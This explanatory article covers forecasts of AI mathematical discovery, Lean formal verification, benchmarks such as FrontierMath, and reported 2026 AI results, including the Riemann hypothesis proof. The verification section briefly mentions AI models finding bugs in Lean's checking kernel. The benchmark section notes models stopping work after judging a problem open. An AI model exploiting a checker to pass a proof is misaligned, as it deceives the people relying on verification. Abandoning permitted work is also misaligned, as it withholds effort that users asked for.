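# Forecasting when AI will make major mathematical discoveries

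## What is being predicted, and what AI has proved so far

Forecasts of AI mathematics estimate when computer systems will settle important open questions in mathematics, and how much of the work they will do without human help. Machine proof is as old as artificial intelligence. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (Yang-Hui He, 2026) traces it to 1956, when Newell, Simon and Shaw wrote a program that proved early theorems of the logic treatise *Principia Mathematica*. The present dispute is about large language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and Claude. Few mathematicians took these models seriously as research tools before 2025.

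People watching the same systems have disagreed widely about dates. In the spring of 2026, Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* quoted Ernest Ryu, who had proved a 1983 conjecture with ChatGPT's help, as expecting "really, really impressive, substantial discoveries assisted by AI" in about a year. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) recounts that a dinner guest asked him on 19 November 2026 when an AI would prove the Riemann hypothesis, the most famous open problem about prime numbers, and guessed, "Still several more years?" He writes that the proof appeared the next morning.

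Ryu expects success soon and the guest does not, but they disagree partly about what counts as success. The guest named a specific problem, the Riemann hypothesis, while Ryu named none, so Ryu's forecast could come true several times with the hypothesis still open.

### Conjectures, proofs and what a computer can check

A conjecture is a statement that mathematicians take seriously but cannot yet show to be true. A proof shows that a statement holds in every case, even if there are infinitely many, by steps that each follow logically from axioms or earlier results. A counterexample is a single case in which the statement fails, which is enough to disprove it. In 1946 Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart, and conjectured that the number cannot grow much faster than n. To refute this unit distance conjecture, someone had to find arrangements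 with more pairs than it allows.

Anyone with a computer algebra program can check some counterexamples in minutes, but expert referees may spend months checking a long proof and can still miss a mistake. This is why there is interest in formal proof. In *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, Thomas Hales (2026) defines a formal proof as one that has been checked exhaustively, in practice by a computer, down to the foundations of mathematics and the rules of logic. Most mathematicians who write formal proofs use the programming language Lean. Its users have built Mathlib, a shared library of definitions and theorems that human experts vet.

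"Checked in Lean" is a strong claim, but it still needs verifying. The 2026 post *…and the proof is checked in Lean*, from Kevin Buzzard's Xena project for teaching Lean to mathematicians, lists the first questions to ask: whether the formal statement matches the one in the paper, whether the code compiles, whether it proves that statement or a different one, and whether the programs that check Lean proofs accept it.

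The post uses Fermat's Last Theorem to show how a formal statement can fail to match the intended one. The theorem is that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. A two-line Lean statement that looks like the theorem compiles but is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Nobody could prove this false statement, which limits the damage. A statement that is accidentally too weak is worse, because a proof of it could be mistaken for a proof of the intended theorem.

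Such mismatches occur in practice. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 722 papers on 372 open problems, about 45% of them with some Lean code. In around 38 of the 290 cases that Xena counts, the code does not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI never claimed that it did. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code proves only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI has since withdrawn three papers that had no Lean code, because of a sign error. Reading the formal statement can also take a lot of work. A Lean version of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, depends on more than 10,000 lines of definitions that Mathlib does not yet contain.

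Compiling is a practical hurdle too. In September 2026 an Anthropic model translated a known proof of Fermat's Last Theorem into Lean, an event that Xena's *FLT* (2026) reported under the subtitle "Anthropic has beaten me to it". The code ran to 13 million lines, and Buzzard's own machine ran out of memory on it. Anthropic had to lend him one with 96 cores. (This was a feat of translation. Andrew Wiles and Richard Taylor had proved the theorem in the 1990s.)

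Lean checks proofs with a small trusted component, the kernel, which can have bugs. AI models became very good at finding such bugs in 2026. *Riemann con leche* (Joachim Breitner, 2026) describes two remedies: exporting the proof and running it through several independently written checkers, and building checkers that are themselves proved correct. Breitner had not seen an AI agent exploit a kernel bug unless asked to.

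### How models learn mathematics, and how people test them

A language model is a neural network, in effect a huge formula with billions of adjustable numbers. Training first fits those numbers to predict the next piece of text across a huge body of writing. This produces fluent mathematical prose that includes errors. Developers then apply reinforcement learning with checkable rewards. The model generates many attempts at a problem, a checker accepts or rejects each one, and training adjusts the numbers to make attempts like the accepted ones more likely. The checker may be Lean or a short program that compares final answers.

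Earlier training relied more on human ratings, which are slow to collect and can reward a wrong proof that sounds confident. Yang-Hui He partly attributes the jump in models' ability in 2026 to the switch to checkable rewards. He also credits using more computation on each question, running several copies of a model that check one another's work, and connecting models to outside software such as Python and Lean.

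A benchmark is a fixed set of problems, with a marking rule, that people use to compare models. The best-known benchmark for hard mathematics is FrontierMath, which the research group Epoch AI launched in late 2024 with funding from OpenAI. Its first three tiers hold about 300 problems, from advanced undergraduate to early graduate level. Tier 4, which He helped to write, contains problems that a professional might work on or give to a very gifted student. Each Tier 4 answer is one exact number, even when the question is abstract, and according to He it has some twenty digits or more. A program can mark the answer, and a lucky guess is next to impossible, but nobody examines the reasoning.

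First Proof, a test held in February 2026, took more work. Mathematicians supplied ten unpublished research problems, and expert referees read the submitted proofs. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (Jin, Ke and Sui, 2026) reports that AI systems obtained passing solutions to seven. In both tests, somebody knew the answers beforehand. A separate set, FrontierMath: Open Problems, consists of problems whose answers nobody knew. Its contributors and referees grade each problem in advance on a scale from "moderately interesting" to "breakthrough". Ten of the 49 problems had been solved by autumn 2026, five of them by AI alone.

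### The results, and who checked them

In July 2025, several AI models solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. Those problems had known answers. By November 2026, AI had settled problems that had been open for decades, and people had checked these results in very different ways.

Polynomial maps use polynomial formulas to send each point to a new point. The Jacobian conjecture is that if such a map's Jacobian determinant, a measure of local stretching, is the same non-zero number everywhere, then another polynomial map must undo it. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and the model Claude Fable produced an explicit counterexample in three dimensions. Terence Tao noted in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (July 2026) that it is extremely quick to verify. The disproof of the unit distance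 conjecture in May had needed human readers, and nine outside mathematicians verified it, The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning*. Jin and colleagues credit that disproof to an unreleased OpenAI model, but He's list gives the model as GPT-5.4.

*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, October 2026) presents a proof, first found by an internal Anthropic model, that two problems can be solved in fewer steps than theorists had long assumed possible. The 3SUM problem is to determine whether any three of n given numbers add up to zero, and the standard methods take about n² steps. The all-pairs shortest paths (APSP) problem is to find the shortest route between every two points of a network, and the standard methods take about n³ steps for n points. The paper lowers the exponents to 1.9992 and 2.9995. Alman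 and Vassilevska Williams, both specialists, simplified and strengthened the model's proof. The result won't make software noticeably faster. For a million numbers, the new 3SUM exponent alone saves about one per cent. But theorists had derived the difficulty of many other problems from the assumption that neither exponent could be lowered, and those conditional results have now lost their basis.

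Three of the year's results concern the Millennium Prize Problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offered a million dollars for each problem in 2000. In September, Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem* covered the announcement of a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe fluid motion. The theorem is that a smooth flow under an outside force can break down in finite time, and by 9 October Hales had listed it among formalised theorems. On 26 October OpenAI released a computer-checked proof that pure quantum Yang–Mills theory, which describes the carriers of the strong nuclear force, is mathematically well defined in four dimensions. The proof covers half of the prize problem, and a committee of five outside experts accepted it in November (Douglas, Gross and colleagues, *Proof by OpenAI of the existence of Quantum Yang-Mills Theory*). Whether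 either result earns a prize depends on the prize rules.

The third is the Riemann hypothesis, the conjecture that all non-trivial zeros of the zeta function, which encodes the prime numbers, lie on a single line. According to Andreas Maier's *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), Alpöge posted a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code on 20 November, but no paper. Within a day, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) answered yes to all four of Xena's questions. The formal statement was already in Mathlib, where number theorists had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code, two separate tools confirmed that it proves exactly that statement, and several independent checkers accepted the proof. Michael Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, ran his own check of all 175,187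 files at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

So mathematicians knew that the proof was right before they knew why. An unnamed expert quoted in Quanta Magazine's *Transformation* said, "The only reason to take this seriously is the Lean formalization." *AI #196* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that Anthropic soon used Claude to cut the code to 76,000 lines. The October release had left readers in a similar position. It included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the best solution to hard optimisation problems. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written a day after the release, said that apparently almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human.

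The VP ≠ VNP conjecture concerns the permanent of a matrix, a square table of numbers with n rows. Each way of choosing one entry from every row, with no two in the same column, gives a product of the chosen entries, and the permanent is the sum of all these products. The determinant is the same sum with a minus sign on half of the products. The signs allow so much cancellation that the determinant can be computed with a number of additions and multiplications polynomial in n. In the late 1970s Leslie Valiant conjectured that no polynomial number of these operations is enough to compute the permanent.

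On 23 November 2026 Anthropic proved the VP ≠ VNP conjecture, and OpenAI proved it later the same day. The Chinese news report *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明* (张, 2026) puts the gap at about four hours. According to *I’ve been drinking wine in my kitchen* (Aaronson, 2026), Anthropic's proof shows that computing the permanent takes at least exp(c·(log n)^(4/3)) operations for some constant c above zero, and OpenAI's gives a bound with 5/4 in place of 4/3. Since a polynomial nᵏ equals exp(k·log n), both bounds eventually outgrow every polynomial, but they stay far below 2ⁿ, which is roughly the number of operations the best known method needs. Both proofs come with Lean code. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, which says that some problems whose solutions are quick to check are not quick to solve. P ≠ NP is still open, and Varun Kanade of Oxford, whom 张 cites, thinks proving it will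 need new methods.

A day later OpenAI settled how fast computers can multiply matrices. The number of steps needed to multiply two n-by-n matrices grows roughly as n to some power ω, and OpenAI showed that ω is 9/4. The value had been an open question since the late 1960s, and Aaronson (2026) writes in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT* that he had often heard colleagues express extreme confidence that it was 2.

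| Date | Result | Announced by | Check | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | Gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad | Google DeepMind, among others | Contest marking: 35 points of 42 | He |
| By Sept 2026 | 13 of some 700 Erdős problems | Harmonic; Google DeepMind | Both systems work with Lean | He |
| May 2026 | Unit distance conjecture is false | OpenAI | Nine outside mathematicians | The Decoder |
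| July 2026 | Jacobian conjecture is false in three or more dimensions | Alpöge, with Claude Fable | Short calculation | Jin and colleagues; Tao |
| 1 Aug 2026 | First non-sofic group (a group that finite permutations cannot approximate) | OpenAI | Written proof under the company's name | He; Quanta Magazine |
| Sept 2026 | Navier–Stokes: a forced flow can break down | OpenAI | Formal proof by October | Scientific American; Hales |
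| 5 Oct 2026 | 3SUM and all-pairs shortest paths hypotheses are false | Alman and Vassilevska Williams, with an Anthropic model | The two authors reworked the proof | Alman and Vassilevska Williams |
| 6 Oct 2026 | 722 papers on 372 open problems | OpenAI | Some Lean code for about 45% | Xena; He |
| 26 Oct 2026 | Quantum Yang–Mills theory exists | OpenAI | Computer check; five outside experts | Douglas, Gross and colleagues |
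| 20 Nov 2026 | Riemann hypothesis | Alpöge, with Claude | Lean and several independent checkers | Lean and Mathlib communities |
| 23 Nov 2026 | VP ≠ VNP | Anthropic, then OpenAI | Lean, for both proofs | Aaronson |
| 24 Nov 2026 | Matrix multiplication exponent is 9/4 | OpenAI | Preprint | Aaronson |

### Three questions in one

Forecasts differ over what counts as a major discovery by AI, including whether a counterexample is enough and how much a human may help. They can also differ over whether they concern particular methods or any method. In August 2026 a research version of Claude raised the proportion of zeta zeros known to be simple and on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. The Oxford number theorist James Maynard praised the work but saw "no pathway for any of these approaches to deal with the actual Riemann hypothesis", TechSpot reported. Maynard was judging those particular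 methods, so a proof by other means does not refute him, even though his remark can look like a failed forecast three months later.

The usual argument for expecting such discoveries soon is based on the training method. If a program can check the answers, more attempts and more computation should produce more solutions. That could hold for precisely stated problems but fail for inventing new theories, because no program can judge whether a new theory is good.

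Ryu had taken a job at OpenAI by the time his forecast appeared in print, and companies that sell the models announced most of the results in the table. Neither fact makes a forecast wrong, and Ryu's came true well within the year he gave. But a forecaster's earlier predictions, scored against what happened, are better evidence of reliability than one success.

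## What makes a mathematical discovery major and original

A forecaster who predicts a major, original discovery by AI may mean that mathematicians badly wanted the answer, that the method was new, that the machine worked alone, or that people learned something from the result. A discovery often meets some of these criteria but not others. In November 2026, the Riemann hypothesis had a correct proof that nobody could explain. In April of that year, a man with no mathematical training had used ChatGPT to solve a far less famous problem by a route that surprised specialists. Two people who agree on all the facts could well disagree about which discovery is bigger.

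### Four properties and how to judge them

Importance is how much mathematicians wanted an answer before they had one. Judges can agree on it fairly well if they use only evidence from before the solution, such as prizes, published lists of problems and the number of people who had tried to solve it. For instance, Erdős offered $300 in 1982 for a proof or disproof of his unit distance conjecture and had raised this to $500 by 1995, according to *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026).

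Mathematicians sometimes want the methods more than the answer. Tao (2026) argued on 3 September that the Navier–Stokes problem matters little for physical applications, because people already know from experience what fluid simulations can and can't do. He worried that a mostly AI-generated solution could spoil the problem as a source of further advances.

Originality is how far the method departs from known ones. To judge it, one can list the ingredients of a proof, find where each first appeared, and ask whether anyone had put them together for this purpose. It also helps to ask people who had worked on the problem whether they had considered the same route. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath* page on its open problems draws a useful line here. If an overlooked result in the literature had already done most of the work, the solution is much weaker evidence of ability. If the AI adapted known results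 in new ways, no discount is due, since much human research does the same. (Timothy Gowers and his group at Cambridge are working on a finer measure, based on how many hints an expert would need to rebuild the proof.)

Autonomy is the share of the work that the AI did without human mathematical help. The work includes choosing the problem, deciding whether to prove or refute it, finding the argument, writing it up and checking it. Recording who did each task is better than giving one overall figure, because judges will weigh the tasks differently. Epoch AI gives most weight to the conceptual part. It notes that in a typical collaboration, the AI works out examples and a human generalises from them to a full solution.

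Bylines are a poor guide to how autonomously an AI worked. Quanta Magazine reports that OpenAI has named no human authors on the results it has posted since May, and that a spokesperson attributed one such paper to "everyone at OpenAI". Anthropic lists Claude as the author, while Google DeepMind still lists its researchers. These policies would produce different bylines for the same division of labour between humans and AI.

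Human understanding of a result means that mathematicians who did not produce it can explain why it is true. A judge can ask an outside specialist to restate the argument, point to the step that makes it work, and say where else it might apply. The answer changes over time, so it needs a date. *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Tao, 20 November 2026) lists three new AI-assisted results from most to least "digested". The first was a human-readable proof that solutions of the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, can break down in finite time. The second was a similar result for the Navier–Stokes equations without an outside force, where the general strategy was clear but the text still needed a professional rewrite. The Generalized Riemann Hypothesis proof came last because it existed only in Lean.

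Even a readable text may not explain what the computer checked. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) summarises a paper in which Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen found that the Lean proof and the written proof of OpenAI's September result about Navier–Stokes do not correspond. Someone who understood the written proof would therefore not understand the one that Lean accepted.

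### The unit distance disproof

Erdős's own arrangement of points was a square grid. The squared distance between two grid points is a sum of two squares, and some numbers are such sums in several ways. For example, 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². Erdős chose a number m that is such a sum in very many ways, so that many pairs of grid points lie √m apart, and then shrank the grid to make this distance 1. This gives about n^(1 + c/log log n) pairs at unit distance, for some constant c. The extra term in the exponent shrinks towards zero as n grows, and Erdős conjectured that it must do so for any arrangement. The best proven upper limit, from 1984, is about n^(4/3).

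The OpenAI model found arrangements with at least n^(1 + ε) pairs, where ε is a fixed positive number. Grid points correspond to the Gaussian integers, which are numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model replaced the Gaussian integers with the integers of larger number systems, called number fields. A field's degree is the number of ordinary fractions needed to specify one of its members. The field containing the Gaussian integers has degree 2.

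Will Sawin, one of the nine mathematicians who wrote up the result, explained why people had probably missed this. The natural way to generalise Erdős's grid is to pick one larger field and take points from an ever larger region. This gives Erdős's bound again for every choice of field, so the calculation gave no reason to think that changing the field would help. The model instead kept the size of the region fixed and let the field's degree grow without limit.

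If f is half the degree, the arrangement has at most Aᶠ points and, up to a factor of two, at least Bᶠ pairs at unit distance, where A and B do not depend on f. If B is larger than A, the number of pairs is at least the number of points raised to the power log B / log A, again up to a factor of two. That power is above 1 and stays the same as f grows, which contradicts the conjecture.

The hard part is keeping A and B constant. In many sequences of fields, a quantity called the discriminant grows too fast and cancels the gain. The model used infinite class field towers, which are sequences of fields in which the discriminant grows slowly enough to avoid this. Golod and Shafarevich had shown that such towers exist, and coding theorists had already used them. In a suitable tower, a fixed prime number splits into more and more factors as the degree grows, and these factors produce the many pairs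 at unit distance. For one explicit choice of fields in the simplified proof, ε is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸. This is too small to make a visible difference in any set of points a person could draw, but any fixed ε above zero refutes the conjecture.

Gowers, a Fields medallist, at first misheard the news as a proof of the conjecture and spent an evening wondering whether it might soon be "all over for mathematicians". He was relieved the next morning to learn it was a disproof. A proof seemed to him to need a major new idea, whereas he could imagine a computer finding a counterexample by trying many things and getting lucky, though he didn't say this had happened. He still wrote that he would have recommended acceptance "without any hesitation" if a human had submitted the paper to the *Annals of Mathematics*, one of the most selective journals, and he thought no earlier AI proof had come close to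 that standard.

Gowers also said that he lacked the background in algebraic number theory to assess the argument in detail. His recommendation is therefore mostly evidence of the paper's importance, because it settled a famous problem in the direction few experts expected. Noga Alon thinks it is fair to say that every mathematician in combinatorial geometry had thought about the problem. Jacob Tsimerman, who had briefly tried and failed to build a counterexample, would have accepted the paper for any journal.

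Opinions on the proof's originality are more mixed. Arul Shankar called it extremely ingenious. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website that catalogues Erdős's problems, saw it as a natural but highly non-trivial extension of Erdős's construction. Melanie Matchett Wood pointed out that closely related ideas were already in the literature and that the AI's paper did not properly cite them. All three can be right if the proof was the first to apply existing tools to this problem.

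The model produced the mathematics in one attempt after people gave it the problem. People then improved the exposition with the help of Codex, an OpenAI coding tool, checked the argument, and came to understand it well enough to simplify it. The model had used many primes, but Sawin noticed that factors of a single prime are enough. The simplified proof takes only a few pages for a reader who has taken a graduate course or two in algebraic number theory.

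### The Jacobian counterexample

The Jacobian conjecture is about when one polynomial map can undo another. For example, the map that sends (x, y) to (x + y², y) has Jacobian determinant 1, and the map that sends (x, y) to (x − y², y) undoes it, as the conjecture predicts. Smithsonian Magazine's *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea* reports that Claude Fable 5 was working on the problem on 19 July 2026. The conjecture was then 87 years old, which is some evidence of its importance.

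A counterexample in three dimensions is quick to verify because checking it takes only two calculations. The first is to work out nine derivatives, combine them into the determinant and check that everything cancels except a constant. The second is to find two different points that the map sends to the same place, which shows that the map has no inverse.

Tao thought it highly unlikely that anyone could have found it by brute force. A polynomial of degree 5 in three variables has 56 coefficients, so a map made of three such polynomials has 168. Even if each coefficient can only be −1, 0 or 1, there are about 10⁸⁰ maps to search.

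So something must have narrowed the search, but we can't tell from the finished formula whether it was a new idea or, say, a long search through a known family of maps. Judges who see only the formula have no basis for agreeing on its originality. They would need a record of how the model found it. On autonomy, at least the choice of problem was human, since Alpöge used the model to approach the conjecture. Anyone can confirm that the example works, but understanding why such a map exists takes more work. Tao called his July post a "digestion" of the counterexample.

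### Erdős problem #1196

Erdős collected more than 1,000 problems. Number 1196, from 1966, concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no member divides another. The primes are the standard example, and {6, 10, 15} is a small one. Castelvecchi (2026) reports in *AI is transforming mathematics. Will it conquer the field?* that Liam Price, who had no formal training in mathematics and had not been to university, got ChatGPT to solve the problem in April 2026.

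People who had tried the problem began by restating it in terms of probability. ChatGPT left it in its original form, but its solution still established an implicit link between whole numbers and probability, according to Tao. Jared Duker Lichtman of Stanford compared this to a chess opening that nobody had considered because of "human aesthetics and convention". The comparison with what specialists had tried is good evidence of originality, but not of depth. An approach can go unused for decades because it looks unpromising and still lead to a short solution.

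The problem's importance is modest. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called the result "reasonably interesting", a description he would not give the earlier AI solutions to Erdős problems. The AI's autonomy is unusually easy to judge, because Price could not have supplied the key idea. He and his collaborator Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, routinely feed ChatGPT's solutions back to it and have it look for errors until it finds none, so they contribute more persistence than mathematics. Barreto later used software from the start-up Math, Inc. to certify the proof in Lean, and specialists could read it and identify what was new.

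### The Riemann hypothesis

Nobody disputes the importance of the Riemann Hypothesis, which Bernhard Riemann posed in 1859, and nobody doubts that the proof is correct. On the day the proof was released, Sutherland (2026) recorded in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that its five main theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms. Williams (2026) notes in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* that the code is probably longer than all the Lean that humans have ever written.

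Alpöge said that he had not released a paper because it would run to more than 250,000 pages. Three days later he admitted that this figure was a joke, and *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as about 60,000. That is still far beyond what people expected of AI in the spring. In May, Thang Luong of Google DeepMind told Castelvecchi that 100-page proofs were still beyond the company's models. Alpöge guessed that most of the material was unnecessary. Anthropic later shortened the code drastically, which supports his guess and makes the proof much easier to check, though it is still code.

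At release, people understood almost none of the proof. Alpöge himself said that the argument drew on "an astounding amount of mathematics" that he was still absorbing, according to TechSpot's *Math's biggest open problem may have fallen to AI* (2026). It is therefore also too early to judge the proof's originality. After a very early look, Tao thought that it used the full power of modern work on arithmetic geometry and the Langlands program, a network of links between number theory and other fields. His comment covers only the existing mathematics that went into the proof. The Lean and Mathlib communities wrote of "new ideas in this proof", but someone has to extract those ideas before anyone can compare them with what was known.

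According to Quanta Magazine, Claude's result seems to have needed the expertise of the human guiding it. Torres describes months of repeated work with Claude, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt. Although Alpöge wrote that Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", the famous November result was produced less autonomously than many of the obscure October results.

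| Case | Importance | Originality | Autonomy | Human understanding |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance | High; a $500 Erdős problem | Known tools, new use | High once people had given the model the problem | Good; a proof of a few pages |
| Jacobian | High; open for 87 years | Unclear from the formula alone | Shared with a mathematician | Easy to check, harder to explain |
| Erdős #1196 | Modest | High; the approach surprised specialists | High; the user had no training | Good |
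| Riemann | As high as any | Too early to judge | Shared; months of expert guidance | Almost none at release |

A forecaster who requires all four properties would find no clear success in this table. One who requires only importance would count three.

### Calling it easy afterwards

Once a machine has solved a problem, people tend to decide that the problem was easy. According to an adage usually attributed to the computer scientist Larry Tesler, AI is whatever has not been done yet. Bloom acknowledged a similar reaction in himself. The unit distance result surprised him very much at first, a little less when he learned that it was a counterexample, and less again when he saw how it extended Erdős's construction.

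He reasoned that to find the counterexample, a good mathematician would have had to spend serious time on the conjecture, try to disprove it even though Erdős believed it, think other number fields were worth exploring, and know enough about class field towers. Few people, if any, met all of these conditions. Wood went further. She believes that if the right experts had started looking for a counterexample a month earlier, and had worked on it for as long as they later spent on the AI's solution, they would have found one. But she added that without the AI's solution, they would have had no particular reason to try. Nobody can test this now because the experts already know the answer.

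Tsimerman was more wary of hindsight. He had thought of using fields of increasing degree and found the idea "very scary", because there are many ways to set up the construction and it is hard to keep one's intuition while working through them. A finished proof doesn't show the other setups that someone would have had to try.

I think both sides have a point here, but about different things.

A short solution is good evidence that a problem was easier than its age suggested, but not that people wanted the answer any less. Erdős's $500 offer was for a proof or disproof of any length.

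Judgements made before a problem is solved can't be revised in this way. On 16 April 2026, a month before the disproof, Bloom published a list of his top ten Erdős problems, partly to rebut the idea that all Erdős problems were trivial. The unit distance problem was the only one on the list from discrete geometry. People had been naming the Riemann hypothesis as a major problem for much longer. *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long warned about the dangers of AI. Yudkowsky argued that one could reasonably ask whether earlier results were just famous problems that happened to be easy for AI, but that this was harder to say of the problem people had most often named in advance.

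### FrontierMath: Open Problems

Epoch AI has a procedure for this kind of advance judgement. It calls its set of open problems "essentially a preregistration of the interestingness of a set of math problems", after the practice of recording a hypothesis before running an experiment. Mathematicians propose problems from their own research that people have tried and failed to solve, and rate on a four-grade scale how much a solution would matter. They also estimate how many mathematicians have seriously tried each one. In the 14-problem pilot, these estimates ranged from 2–4 to 50–100. The mathematicians also guess how long the best-placed mathematician, working full time, would need for an even chance of success. These times ranged from 1–4 weeks to 3–10 years, and the contributors warned that the guesses might be no better than noise.

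A computer program must be able to check every proposed solution. Some problems ask for one object, such as a polynomial with certain symmetries, that is very hard to find but easy to test. Others ask for a construction that works for every whole number. No program can test infinitely many cases, so the solver submits an algorithm, and the checker runs it on large numbers for which nobody has a construction. When the pilot came out, GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Deep Think could generally solve warm-up versions with known answers but showed little promise on the open problems. Sometimes they identified a problem as open and stopped working on it.

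The ten solutions found by autumn 2026, out of 49 problems, came from all four grades:

| Grade | Example from the pilot | Solved | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderately interesting | Build networks that give a better bound on a Ramsey number | 6 of 22 | 27% |
| Solid result | Construct a family of surfaces with arbitrarily many singular points | 2 of 18 | 11% |
| Major advance | Find a degree-23 polynomial whose symmetries form the Mathieu group M₂₃ | 1 of 6 | 17% |
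| Breakthrough | Give an algorithm that decides whether a knot has unknotting number one | 1 of 3 | 33% |

The share of problems solved does not fall steadily as the grade rises. It is 20% (8 of 40) for the two lower grades together and 22% (2 of 9) for the two higher grades. This is weak evidence, because the higher grades contain so few problems that one more or one fewer solution would change the comparison, but it does not support the idea that AI will take longer to solve important problems. The totals do not show which five of the ten AI solved alone.

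Some of the 39 unsolved problems may have no solution. Epoch AI aimed for problems that their contributors thought were at least 80% likely to be solvable as stated. If exactly 80% of the 49 problems are solvable, the ten solved are about a quarter of the solvable ones.

Grading beforehand answers the complaint about hindsight because the person who set the grade had not seen the solution. If a "breakthrough" turns out to have a two-page answer, critics can say that the contributor misjudged its difficulty, but not that nobody cared about it until a machine solved it. Because the list is fixed, a count of 10 out of 49 also includes the failures. Litt observed that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from running through whole lists of problems and solving some of them, and Wood pointed out that one published success does not show all the times AI was wrong.

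The grades measure only importance, however, and each begins as one specialist's opinion of a problem from their own research. Epoch AI listed in advance other factors that could make a solution less impressive: substantial human help, an overlooked earlier result, a huge conventional computer search, or a checker that accepts something the contributor did not intend. Someone still has to judge whether any of these apply after each solution is produced. A correct answer also doesn't need an explanation, so the program would accept the right degree-23 polynomial from a solver who could not say where it came from.

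The need for a checking program also limits which problems can enter the set. Epoch AI excludes searches for counterexamples to conjectures that mathematicians generally believe, because a failure to find one would be uninformative. That rule would have excluded the unit distance problem. Epoch AI also chose not to use Lean, which it considered too immature at the time, so it could not include problems whose solution is a proof, such as the Riemann hypothesis. The remaining problems tend to be concrete, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they may not require theory-building. AI may be unusually good at problems that a short program can check. If so, it would solve a smaller share of a random sample of open problems.

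## Mathematical ability as optimisation over classes of problems

Epoch AI admits an open problem to its set only if a program can check the answer. Some forecasters of AI mathematics think this matters more than how hard the problem looks. They treat mathematical ability as a success rate on a class of checkable problems, and discovery as a matter of optimisation. Developers can raise the success rate by training a model, and users can make up for a low rate by letting the model try many times.

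### The definition, with an example

A problem class is a probability distribution D over problems x. It comes with a checker V(x, y), which returns 1 if y is a correct solution to x and 0 if it isn't. Write p(x) for the chance that one attempt at x passes the checker. If the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p(x))ᵏ, so at least one succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ. The model's ability on the class, with a budget of k attempts, is the average of this success probability over D:

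ability(D, k) = E[1 − (1 − p(x))ᵏ], with x drawn from D

Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026), in *More Bang for the Buck*, use the same definition under its usual name, pass@k. For a single problem it gives these figures:

| Chance per attempt, p | Attempts, k | p × k | Chance of at least one success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 1,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 1 | 63% |
| 0.0001 | 30,000 | 3 | 95% |
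| 0.001 | 1,000 | 1 | 63% |

When p is small, the chance of success is close to 1 − e^(−pk), so it depends almost entirely on pk. Training that multiplies p by ten therefore raises the chance of success about as much as making ten times as many attempts.

A forecaster then has to decide which class a discovery belongs to and when p times the affordable k will be large enough. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the product is 0.003 today for some open problem, and that better models and cheaper computation together multiply it by ten each year. After three years the product reaches 3, which gives a 95% chance of success. A forecaster who overestimates p a hundredfold gets the date wrong by only two years. But no budget is enough if the solution needs an idea the model never produces, because p is then zero.

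### Choosing the class

Nobody can measure p directly for a problem that no model has solved. After 1,000 failures, p could easily be 0.0005, or it could be zero. Forecasters therefore look at how often AI has solved other problems of the same kind, and that rate depends heavily on the kind they choose. By autumn 2026, AI had solved ten of Epoch AI's 49 open problems, about 20%. Two AI systems had solved 13 of some 700 Erdős problems, about 2%. The systems and the effort also differed, so the gap doesn't reflect difficulty alone.

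Problems can also be grouped by the type of result. *AI and Human Approaches to Mathematical Problem Solving* (Ding, 2026) labels 11 AI results: six resolutions of a stated problem, three disproofs or counterexamples, and two cases of substantial progress. A forecaster who expected AI to find only counterexamples would have missed most of these results. The labels depend partly on wording, though. Ding counts showing that a fluid flow can break down as a resolution, but this requires producing such a flow, which is much like finding a counterexample. All 11 results are reported successes, so they can't be used to calculate a success rate for any class.

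Even a correct average for a class can mislead, because p varies so much within it. If half the problems in a class have p = 0.1 and the other half have p = 0.00001, 100 attempts at each problem would solve almost all of the first half and almost none of the second, about 50% in total. If every problem had the average p, about 0.05, the same number of attempts would solve 99%.

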